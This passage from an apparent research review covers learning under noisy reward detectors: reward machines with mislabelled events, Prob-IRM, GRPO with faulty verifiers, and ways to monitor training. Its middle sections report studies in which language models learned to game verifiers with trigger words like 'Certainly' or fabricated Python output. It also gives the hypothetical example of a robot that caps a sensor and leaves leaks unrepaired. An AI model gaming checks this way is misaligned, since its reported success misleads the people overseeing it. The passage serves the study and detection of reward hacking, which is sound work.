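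Predicting the state from the whole history worked about as well as the oracle in every environment. The network without a reward machine made little progress in any of them, although the first theorem says that it could have succeeded in principle. Results for the other two methods depended on the task:

| Task | Trusting each label | Independent updating | Predicting from history |
|---|---|---|---|
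| Gold mine | Digs up pyrite and takes it to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |

The car has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses. The light is red less than half the time, so a method that picks the more probable label always concludes that the car hasn't run a red light. Independent updating still assigns some probability to a violation, and the car learns to drive forwards and wait.

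In the kitchen, each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already. A robot outside can't see which ones are done. With independent updating, it treats every step as a new 1/3 chance that each chore is done. After ten steps, it puts the chance that all three are done at about 95%, when the correct figure is still 1/27, or about 4%. The robot that trusts each label is also wrong, because it assumes that no chore is done, but this assumption leads it to enter the kitchen, where it can see what needs doing.

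In Colour Matching, all three methods learned good policies, although only the third tracked the machine's state accurately on a fixed set of random episodes. The labels were most doubtful near the maximum distance that counts as touching a pillar, and a trained robot could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer. A policy can sometimes avoid or seek out situations where its detector is unreliable.

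Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o label pictures of the traffic light task without extra training. For the first two methods, it was nearly as good as a model trained on the true labels. The third method can't use a general-purpose model so directly, because it needs a predictor for the states of a particular machine. Some transitions may also be too rare for that predictor to learn.

### Training without the true reward

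All these robots received the true reward during training. This didn't prevent the mistakes, because the reward changed the policy but not the formula for the belief that the policy relied on. Li and colleagues also used the machine's true state to train the predictor of that state, and they leave training without true rewards to future work.

A company without the true reward could instead pay the robot according to the belief. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, do this for tasks that pay 1 for success and −1 for failure. They show that the expected reward for a step is

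(increase in the probability of success) − (increase in the probability of failure).

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final probability of success minus the final probability of failure. So if the belief is correct given everything the robot has observed, their total equals the true reward on average, whatever the policy.

A robot that digs once in the 0.3 cell and goes to the depot would get a reward of 0.3. This is right on average over many mines in which such cells contain gold 30% of the time. But in this mine the cell contains pyrite, and the robot would never learn that from these rewards. It could learn it from the true reward, which would be zero every time it took the pyrite to the depot.

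If the belief is inaccurate, the rewards will be too. With independent updating, the robot would receive 0.657 for three digs in the same cell and 0.972 for ten. In the experiment, each step carried a penalty of 0.02 and digging carried none, so a robot rewarded this way could do better by digging repeatedly in a nearby doubtful cell, exploiting a repeated false positive, than by crossing the mine to the gold.

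A company that wants to reward sequences has to audit sequences, because an audit of single labels wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose every dig in one mine has an independent 30% chance of producing gold, while in another mine 30% of cells produce gold every time and the rest never do. An inspector who checks one dig per cell finds gold 30% of the time in both mines, and has to check several digs in the same cell to tell them apart.

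### Labels that no reward machine fits

The designer may not know the reward machine either, and may want the robot to work it out from experience. Errors in the labels can make this impossible. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, give an example with ten cells in two rows of five. The robot earns 1 for taking coffee to the office without hitting an obstacle, and it mislabels four of the ten cells. One successful trip looks like this:

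| Cell | True label | Observed label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, 1st | none | none | 0 |
| Top row, 2nd | coffee | coffee and obstacle | 0 |
| Top row, 3rd | none | none | 0 |
| Top row, 4th | none | office | 0 |
| Bottom row, 4th | office | office | 1 |

If the correct machine reads the observed labels, it registers a collision at the second cell and gives no reward, even though the robot received one. A different machine could handle this error by treating "coffee and obstacle" as coffee.

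No machine that reads only the labels can correct for the error in the fourth cell. Suppose the robot makes the same trip, but at the fourth cell it drives into the outer wall and stays where it is. The observed labels are the same as before, ending with "office" twice, but the reward is now 0. The machine can't give a reward of 1 for one trip and 0 for the other. A consistent mistake is therefore harmless if it only renames a fact, but not if it gives two different facts the same label.

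Verginis and colleagues' robot keeps a probability for every label in every cell, and updates it with Bayes' rule each time it makes an observation. When these probabilities have changed enough, it discards its machine and its examples and starts again. They also suggest limiting the machine's number of states, because if the machine being sought doesn't exist, the search could otherwise keep producing larger ones.

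They prove that the robot eventually finds an equivalent machine and a policy that accomplishes the task, provided it observes its true rewards, its episodes are long enough, and its estimated labels are, from some point on, more likely to be right than wrong. Pyrite that always looks like gold would violate the last condition. The method also assumes that each cell keeps its label, so it doesn't work if the layout changes between episodes.

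### Learning the machine from noisy histories

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which searches for a simple reward machine that explains most of the plausible labels, without determining which labels are true. The version that Parać and colleagues published in October 2026 also works in continuous environments.

Prob-IRM makes two strong assumptions. Each event's probability depends only on its own sensor's current report, and the robot always knows for certain whether an episode has ended in success, ended in failure or not ended. A human supervisor might provide this information. Since the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, knowing the outcome amounts to knowing the true reward. Prob-IRM therefore still needs one correct verdict per episode, but it needs no true labels for the events along the way.

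The main test environment is an office of 12 × 9 cells, where the simplest task is to fetch coffee and take it to the office without stepping on a decoration. The method works as follows:

1. **Turn reports into probabilities.** Suppose two of the 108 cells have coffee machines and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time in both directions. When it reports coffee, the probability that coffee is really there is only 65%, because so few cells have any.
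2. **Draw possible histories.** For each episode, the method draws ten versions of what might have happened, including each event with its own probability. It then deletes steps without events and immediate repetitions.
3. **Weight the examples.** Identical versions become one example with a larger weight. The method also gives more weight to examples of rare outcomes, so that a few successes can count against many failures.
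4. **Search for a machine.** A program called ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest total of its own length and the weights of the examples it fails to explain. This is a form of *inductive logic programming*, which learns logical rules from examples.
5. **Train a policy.** The robot tracks the new machine's state by independent updating, and its reward is the change in its belief, as described above.
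6. **Check the machine.** After each episode, the method compares the belief with the known outcome.

A single contradiction proves that a machine is wrong if the labels are perfect, but with noisy labels it may come from a sensor error. Prob-IRM therefore computes −log(the probability that the belief assigned to the actual outcome) and looks for a new machine when the average exceeds 0.6, which means the typical probability is below about 55%. It replaces the old machine only if the new one has a better score, and then trains the policy from scratch. After a search, it waits a minimum number of episodes before checking again.

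A trained robot tends to repeat the same successful route, so its new histories rarely include failures or alternative routes. To avoid forgetting these cases, the 2026 version also generates examples from the current machine and gives those examples a quarter of the normal weight.

The robot also receives shaping rewards for progress. Each state has a potential, which is higher when fewer transitions remain before success, and the method averages these potentials over the belief. Success has the highest potential instead of a potential of zero, so in episodes that end, the shaping isn't strictly neutral and gives the robot an extra incentive to finish.

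### How well Prob-IRM works

Parac and colleagues tested three office tasks and three tasks in WaterWorld, where the robot floats among moving balls and has to touch balls of certain colours in order. In most tests, only the sensor for the first event was noisy. They set its accuracy so that a positive report was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time.

The 80% setting is less noisy than it sounds. If two of 108 cells have coffee, a sensor that is wrong only 0.5% of the time gives one false report for every four true ones. But even this sensor's errors would add up to about two false reports in an episode of 500 steps.

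Prob-IRM solved all three office tasks and did about as well as a robot with the correct, handwritten machine, though it took longer to train. Its results got worse only at the 80% setting on the hardest office task, visiting four places in order, and one set of maps accounted for that decline. It also solved all three WaterWorld tasks.

A method that learns machines but ignores noise did well in the office with perfect sensors and badly with noisy ones. It failed on the hardest WaterWorld task even without noise. Parac and colleagues attribute this failure to their setup, which gave the method too many examples at once, so the search ran out of time. A recurrent network without a machine never reliably solved an office task. It learned two of the WaterWorld tasks, but more slowly.

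When all three sensors for the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the correct machine. With the correct machine, small chances of false coffee and office reports accumulate at every step, and independent updating never reverses them. The belief in success can then reach 50%, which ends the episode before the robot has finished. The machine Prob-IRM learned described the task less accurately, but the false belief grew more slowly.

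Parac and colleagues also varied parts of the method:

- **Trusting labels above a threshold.** With 80% sensors, a threshold of 0.7 worked well. A threshold of 0.9 rejected every event, so the robot learned nothing.
- **The preference for short machines.** If the examples' total weight was too low, the search chose machines that were too simple to solve the coffee-and-mail task reliably.
- **The relearning threshold.** Values from 0 to 2 gave similar results, because the method keeps the old machine unless the new one scores better.
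- **Learned sensors.** With trained classifiers in place of simulated sensors, both Prob-IRM and the correct machine ended with mediocre policies, and Prob-IRM's was only slightly worse.
- **Longer tasks.** With 80% sensors, results were good for sequences of up to three places, began to decline at four and collapsed at five. The chance of recording a successful episode without any label errors shrinks exponentially with the length of the task.

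Harder problems also took much more computation. The search for machines took less than 1% of the running time on the two simpler office tasks. On the four-place task with 80% sensors, it averaged 27% and reached 75% in the worst case. In the 2024 experiments, the coffee task didn't finish within 24 hours when all the sensors were noisy and only 50% of their positive reports were right. Parać and colleagues put the practical limit for that figure at about 75%.

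### Where the learned machine can go wrong

Prob-IRM makes the same error as in the gold mine example. When a robot reaches a cell where its sensor reports coffee, its belief that it has coffee is 65%. If it stays there and gets the same report twice more, independent updating raises the belief to 88% and then 96%. The belief should stay at 65% if the sensor is repeating one error, and should exceed 99% after the second report if the errors are independent. The computed figures are wrong in both cases because the formula treats each step as another chance to find coffee rather than as another report on the same cell. Parac and colleagues say that this made little difference in their experiments. They didn't adopt Li and colleagues' solution because it requires true labels in training.

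The search can also alternate between two machines forever. Suppose a robot succeeds by reaching either A or B, each transition adds a penalty of 6, and the examples' weights add up to 10. After one success at A, the search learns a machine that accepts only A. After one success at B, each example weighs 5, so ignoring B adds a smaller penalty than a transition for it would. After a second success at B, the weights are about 3 and 7. A machine for B alone now has a total penalty of 6 + 3 = 9, compared with 13 for A alone and 12 for both, so the search switches to B. More successes at A can switch it back. But each switch eventually needs more episodes than the last, and the hundredth would need about 500 million, so Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice.

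The last problem would remain even with perfect sensors. Suppose the only way into the office leads past the coffee machine, so every robot that reaches the office has collected coffee. The shortest reward machine consistent with every success is then "reach the office", which omits the coffee. It gives the right reward for every history that can occur in the building, but if someone later opened a second door to the office, it would also reward the robot for arriving without coffee.

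To rule out that machine, the method would need examples of impossible histories that the machine accepts. Parac and colleagues describe an earlier approach that generates such examples up to a chosen length, and note that the right length depends on the task. They suggest that a more general solution may need an explicit model of which events cause which others.

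## Training on an imperfect detector and reading the results

Most of the evidence about training on a faulty detector comes from language models. Researchers can train the same model twice on the same questions, once with an accurate verifier and once with a faulty one, and compare the results. These experiments show that the kind of error often matters more than the error rate.

### What the group mean removes

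GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. Let Eᵢ be 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the errors are class-conditional, the answer's reward is

rᵢ = a + J × Eᵢ + eᵢ,

where eᵢ is a random error that averages zero. The mean reward of the group is a + J × Ē + ē, where the bars stand for group averages. Subtracting it leaves

rᵢ − r̄ = J × (Eᵢ − Ē) + (eᵢ − ē).

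The false-positive rate a is part of every reward in the group, so it cancels. The remaining signal is, on average, J times the signal from a perfect verifier. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and the verifier has the leak sensor's error rates. With a perfect verifier, a correct answer scores 0.75 above the group mean and a wrong one scores 0.25 below it. With the faulty verifier, these differences average 0.525 and 0.175, which are 70% as large.

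GRPO then divides by σ, the standard deviation of the verdicts, so in a large group the average advantage of a correct answer is J/σ higher than that of a wrong one.

### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues use this result to predict how training on a question proceeds. In their simplest analysis, the model answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and training adjusts the single number z.

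1. A correct answer with advantage A changes z by (1 − p)A, and a wrong answer with advantage A changes it by −pA.
2. Correct answers make up a share p of the total, and their average advantage is higher by J/σ. The average change in z is therefore p(1 − p) × J/σ.
3. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.
4. With learning rate η, p therefore changes at the rate η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

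Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is positive, p rises towards 1. If J is negative, p falls towards 0, and if J is 0, p only drifts by chance. As long as J is positive, errors slow the learning but don't change where p ends up.

Detector errors slow the late stage of training more than the earlier stages. With the leak sensor's error rates, the equation implies that going from 10% to 90% correct takes 1.6 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, but going from 90% to 99% takes 3.9 times as many. When nearly all answers are correct, a perfect verifier's verdicts hardly vary, so σ is small and dividing by it amplifies the effect of the few remaining mistakes. If the verifier rejects 20% of correct answers, σ stays near 0.4 and this amplification is lost.

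The analysis assumes that groups are so large that averages are exact, that each update is small, and that errors are independent, with rates that don't depend on the content of the answer. It also assumes that the model answers correctly some of the time, because p stays at 0 if it starts there, and that there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty and a positive J, p settles somewhere between its original value and 1. If J is negative, the penalty keeps p from falling to 0, but p still ends up below its original value.

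Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the result of the unit tests as the truth and flipped it at random. Each row after the first is an average over five runs:

| a | b | J | Accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
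| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and lost almost all its ability when it was slightly negative. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, so they can't show whether the models with faulty verifiers would eventually have caught up.

The two rows with J = 0.3 also fit the equation, because their σ differs. If the model solves every problem 12.8% of the time, the verifier that rejects 70% of correct programs passes few programs, so σ is 0.19 and J/σ is 1.56. The verifier that accepts 70% of wrong programs passes most programs, so σ is 0.44 and J/σ is 0.68. False positives therefore do more harm than false negatives while the model is usually wrong. The formula gives the opposite result once the model is usually right.

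### How many random errors training tolerates

Plesner and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B scored within 1 point of what it reached with accurate tests when they flipped the test results for up to 20% of groups. The loss was still small at 30% but serious at 40%, where the best score was 0.817, compared with 0.900 with accurate tests. At 50% the best score fell to 0.599, which is still above the untrained model's 0.487. One reason may be that the penalty for badly formatted answers was never flipped, so the model could still learn the format.

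The score also depends on which results flip together. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups flipped, 0.864 when each answer flipped independently, and 0.854 when each test result did. Flipping a whole group reverses all its advantages, so the model takes about one step backwards for every nine forwards. If all the answers in a group are equally good, they stay tied, whereas independent flips break such ties and reward some wrong answers over others that are no worse. Most of these comparisons used only one or two seeds (runs that differ only in their random numbers), and all used the same 90 validation problems. Plesner and colleagues say their results don't establish a general tolerance threshold.

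The tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi summarise a 2025 study by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for a share of mathematics questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% for accurate rewards. With 50% flipped, J is 0 and the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

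The training budget and the penalty for moving away from the original model also matter. El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed budget and such a penalty in their experiments, for which Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

A model can't learn to produce a random error, but it can learn to produce one that depends on what it writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call errors that depend on the question or the answer *systematic*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built various errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. After 500 steps, the models answered this share of new sums correctly:

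| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
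| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false negatives did little harm, because the models learned to avoid them. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives have the opposite effect, because the model gains by producing more of them. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the model put the word in front of solutions that were mostly correct. Soon almost every answer passed, so the answers in a group no longer differed in reward and learning stopped. With "python" as the trigger, the model learned to write something like a Python program and make up its output, because the verifier rewarded this way of answering even though it gets sums wrong.

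Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the answers containing it. A positive value means that these answers are better than average. They trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
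|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases correlated with correct answers became more common, and accuracy levelled off early. "Reason step by" was common and correlated with wrong answers, and the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" was also correlated with wrong answers but was rarer, and training on correct answers eliminated it before it could become common.

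The initial error rate wouldn't have revealed any of this. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It made fewer errors at the start than a verifier that accepted both, but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

A trigger also has to work reliably for models to exploit it. When "python" produced a false positive 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower than with an accurate verifier but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit it, probably because a wrong answer containing the word then earned only 0.5 on average, and they could earn more by getting the sums right. Suppose a plastic cap likewise blocked the gas sensor only half the time. An open leak with a capped sensor would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 on average, so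 a robot that can seal more than 64% of its leaks would earn more by trying to repair them than by capping sensors and leaving the leaks open.

These errors were artificial and the task was simple, although the main patterns also appeared with other seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters. A model also can't exploit a trigger that it never produces. One model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. Language models used as judges can also have exploitable false positives, and some policies have found them during training.

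### Using a trusted checker for some of the steps

If a trusted checker is too expensive to use all the time, the designer could use it for some training steps and the faulty verifier for the rest. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used the trusted checker on every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. For the "python" trigger, using it on every tenth step only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

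In most cases the models kept using the trigger, and a still rose to 1. They learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. The faulty verifier then passed every answer, so from that point the models learned only from the trusted steps. A repair robot trained this way might seal the leak and also cap the sensor. If the company later stopped the trusted checks, it could no longer use the sensor to tell good repairs from failed ones.

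### Errors that the model did not exploit

Some errors repeat every time but don't give the model a trigger it can use. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* provides an example in its comparison of weak software tests (about three per problem) with hardened ones (about 105 per problem). A wrong program that passed the weak tests would pass them every time. The paper's author registered the main analyses in advance.

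After 400 steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the hardened tests scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out problems than one trained without them. The study's upper limit for this difference was 0.75 points, half the margin fixed in advance. The share of rewards that went to wrong programs didn't grow during training, or in 800-step runs with two other models, though for one of those models the test could easily have missed a modest increase.

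*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found no sign that the model learned to exploit the tests, although it had opportunities to do so. In about 12% of the groups in which any program passed, every passing program was wrong. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. In the largest persistent source of false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so they had no obvious trick in common. The result is limited to small models and short training, and a more capable model might find a trick that these did not.

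Wrong reference answers do more harm. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained entirely on wrong answers to mathematics problems came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset, in which the "wrong" answers were a model's own mistakes, and found that 16.4% of them were correct. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong reference answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Training with random numbers as reference answers left the model worse than before training.

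When the reference is one of the model's own mistakes, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts the mistake. For that question b is 1 and a is above 0, so J is negative, and the analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts that accuracy on it will fall towards zero. Accuracy on new questions fell much less, probably because mistakes on different questions have little in common that the model could carry over.

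Zhu and Kang found similar harm from ordinary human errors. In a sample of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, 62% needed correcting. Models trained on the original sample were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

The titles of two of these papers seem to contradict each other. Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier "good enough", and Zhu and Kang call noisy data "destructive". Gupta and Joshi point out that they studied different kinds of error. Together with the other experiments, they suggest the following pattern:

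| Kind of error | Does it repeat for the same answer? | Can the model use it on new questions? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | No | No | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final score |
| Weak tests | Yes | Not in the runs so far | Inflated training reward, little change in ability |
| Wrong reference answers | Yes | Hardly | A loss that grows with the share of wrong answers |
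| A false positive with a reachable trigger | Yes | Yes | Plateau or collapse |

A verifier's random errors average out over many updates, so it can be good enough if J is well above zero. An error that repeats doesn't average out, and it is most dangerous if a single habit of the learner triggers it on many questions. Forward and backward correction were designed for errors with fixed rates, and Gupta and Joshi found no tests of either method on false positives that a learner can exploit.

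Most of the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

### The dispute over random rewards

If a verifier accepts answers at random, J is 0 and the model should only drift. But Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition.

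Researchers disagree about the reason. Shao and colleagues suspect clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of an output. Suppose an update can raise a probability by at most a fifth. An output with a probability of 10% can then rise only to 12%, but one with a probability of 90% is not held back, because its limit would be 108% and a probability can't exceed 100%. Clipping may therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen's mathematics models tend to reason in computer code, which often helps them.

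A second explanation is that the model's earlier training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards leads the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

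*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that the gains depend on the strength of the model. A strong model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them. The paper also argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, which also appear in models from other families.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, find that none of these accounts is complete. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models couldn't have memorised. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. Each combination had 16 runs:

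| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the number of wrong answers that received a reward can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability that the model already has but rarely uses. The gain also depended on the prompt. When they replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%.

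The best runs are partly due to luck. In the second row, the run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. The last row is stronger evidence because its average gain would still be about 12 points without the best run.

The dispute remains open, but an improvement during training doesn't by itself show that the verifier was informative. The designer also has to compare that improvement with the gains from random rewards and from rewards for format alone.

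### Monitoring a training run

The training reward alone can't show whether training is working, because a model that answers every sum wrongly can still earn the maximum from a verifier that accepts "python". Gupta and Joshi recommend a set of measurements for studies of faulty verifiers, and most of them are just as useful to a designer. Combined with the methods of the experiments above, they give the following procedure:

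1. **Look for weak spots before training.** *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and checked which ones passed the weak tests but failed the hardened ones. In training, wrong programs earned 45.9% of the rewards on the problems this flagged, and 2.1% on the rest. The errors were so concentrated that repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half of them.
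2. **Record the verifier's exact configuration.** Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different ways. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes how to find such errors without human judgement. If a rewrite keeps the meaning of a correct answer and the verifier rejects it, that is certainly a false negative. If a rewrite changes the meaning and still passes, that is a false positive.
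3. **Log a trusted reward beside the training reward.** At regular intervals, check a random sample of the model's outputs with the best method available. With 200 outputs, the standard error of the success rate is at most 3.5 points.
4. **Measure a and b on the model's own outputs, at least at the start and the end.** The rates can change as the model does. Measure them separately, and compare outputs that share a phrase, a format or a length, because an average can hide a trigger.
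5. **Repeat the run with several seeds and more than one family of models.** In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their seed collapsed. A designer who had tried one seed could easily have missed the problem.
6. **Test on problems newer than the model, and allow several attempts as well as one.** In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model trained on wrong answers beat the untrained model on the first attempt but solved fewer problems when both had several attempts.

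For the repair robot, the third step means pressure-testing a random sample of pipes throughout training. The company can then compare the sensor's reports with the tests. If the robot seals a share p of its leaks, the difference between the training reward and the true success rate is

a(1 − p) − bp.

With a false positive rate of a = 0.1 and a false negative rate of b = 0.2, the training reward minus the true success rate is +0.04 when the robot seals 20% of its leaks and −0.17 when it seals 90%. As long as the error rates stay the same, this difference should therefore fall as the robot improves. If it rises instead, the error rates have changed. The robot may have learned to avoid false negatives, which is harmless, or it may have learned to produce false positives, which is a problem. Measuring a and b separately shows which of these has happened.

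### What plateau, divergence and collapse look like

With both rewards on one chart, the designer can tell several outcomes apart:

| Pattern | Training reward | Trusted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Rises slowly | Rises slowly towards the level of accurate training |
| Plateau | Keeps rising, often to near its maximum | Rises, then stalls |
| Divergence | Keeps rising | Starts to fall |
| Collapse | Can stay near its maximum | Falls to a very low level |

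If learning is only delayed, the designer can keep training, or improve the verifier if the budget is short. In a plateau, more training rarely helps, because the verifier passes nearly every answer and the groups no longer contain any differences to learn from. The designer should look for what the wrongly accepted answers have in common and fix the verifier there. If both rewards stall together and a hasn't risen, exploitation is probably not the cause. The model may have reached the limit of its ability, or the verifier may be rejecting every answer to a certain kind of question, in which case b would be high for those questions.

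The verifier's reward and the true score can diverge early in training. When Plesner and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters as the verifier, the true score peaked at 0.704 by the 40th step and then fell to 0.652, while the verifier's reward kept rising. With a verifier of 30 billion parameters, the true score reached 0.871 and stayed near that level. They did only one training run with each verifier. A designer who sees the verifier's reward rise while a trusted reward falls should stop training, return to the last model saved before the fall, and repair the verifier before continuing.

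## Gathering evidence that separates the objectives

Regular pressure tests can show that the robot has started to exploit the gas sensor, but only in the situations where someone runs them. If the objectives "seal the leak" and "make the sensor read 'sealed'" agree on every repair checked so far, the company needs an observation where they differ, such as a pressure test of an open leak with a capped sensor.

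### Judging a state from outside it

The negative theorems on corrupt rewards assume that the learner sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a false report. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled feedback*, which drops this assumption. In each state, the learner receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state, which may be a different one. The report is blank if the learner can't observe that state's reward from its current state.

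Suppose the robot works at two sites and receives its reward reports by radio. Interference may corrupt whatever it receives at one of the sites, but not at both. The true reward at each site is 0 or 1, and the reports give 0 for the first site and 1 for the second. With ordinary feedback, the robot receives each site's report only at that site. With decoupled feedback, it receives both reports at both sites. The table shows where there would have to be interference for each possible pair of true rewards:

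| True rewards (first site, second site) | Ordinary feedback | Decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Neither site | Neither site |
| 0, 0 | Second site | Both sites |
| 1, 1 | First site | Both sites |
| 1, 0 | Both sites | Both sites |

Since at most one site has interference, a robot with ordinary feedback can rule out only the last row. A robot with decoupled feedback can rule out every row except the first, so it knows the true rewards.

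### Safe states and majority votes

Everitt and colleagues generalise this example. Suppose at most q states are corrupt, and the learner can get from any state to any other. It can then learn every true reward if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The learner can observe the state's reward from a safe state, where reports are always correct.
- The learner can observe the state's reward from more than 2q states.

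In the first case, a single report is enough. In the second, the learner takes a majority vote. At most q of the reports are wrong, so at least q + 1 are correct. The correct reports all agree, so they form a majority even if the wrong ones also agree with each other. If q = 2, five reports include at least three correct ones, but four reports could produce a tie.

The rest of the proof shows that a learner wandering at random will collect all the necessary reports in a finite time. With S states, A actions and a longest journey of D steps (on average, by the best route), the expected time is at most

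4D × A^(2D) × S³.

For ten states, four actions and D = 3, this is about 49 million steps. A learner that planned its journeys should need far fewer.

Once the learner knows the true rewards, a standard algorithm can bring its average regret per step down to zero. Everitt and colleagues show that the Bayesian learner, which did badly with ordinary feedback, now achieves this too, because it minimises regret averaged over its prior. If it kept losing a fixed amount per step in any task it considered possible, that average would eventually exceed the average for a learner that first explored at random and then used what it had found.

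### Errors that every observer shares

The majority vote fails if every observer makes the same mistake. Suppose the robot plugs a leak with a material that fails after a month, and five inspectors each run a pressure test on the day of the repair. All five will conclude that the leak is sealed. In the theorem's terms, all five vantage points are corrupt, so q is at least 5 and the learner would need more than ten vantage points. Without a limit on corruption, the learner can't distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one in which all states are corrupt in the same way.

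The theorem's assumption is most plausible for faults in the learner's own senses, such as radio interference, because these depend on where the learner is, not on which state the report describes. A supervisor's bias, however, may affect reports everywhere. Records can also carry an error into a safe place. An evaluator in the workshop who judges repairs from the gas sensor's log is relying on data that a cap has already corrupted. An independent pressure test avoids this problem.

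Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare ways of learning what people want. A person's actions help only partly, because the learner sees them only in its current state, and they mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Stories can describe any state, and the learner can receive them in many states. In a form of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully, and can do so while the learner is back in a safe laboratory. Everitt and colleagues expect learners that combine several of these sources to be the safest.

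### Paying to see the reward

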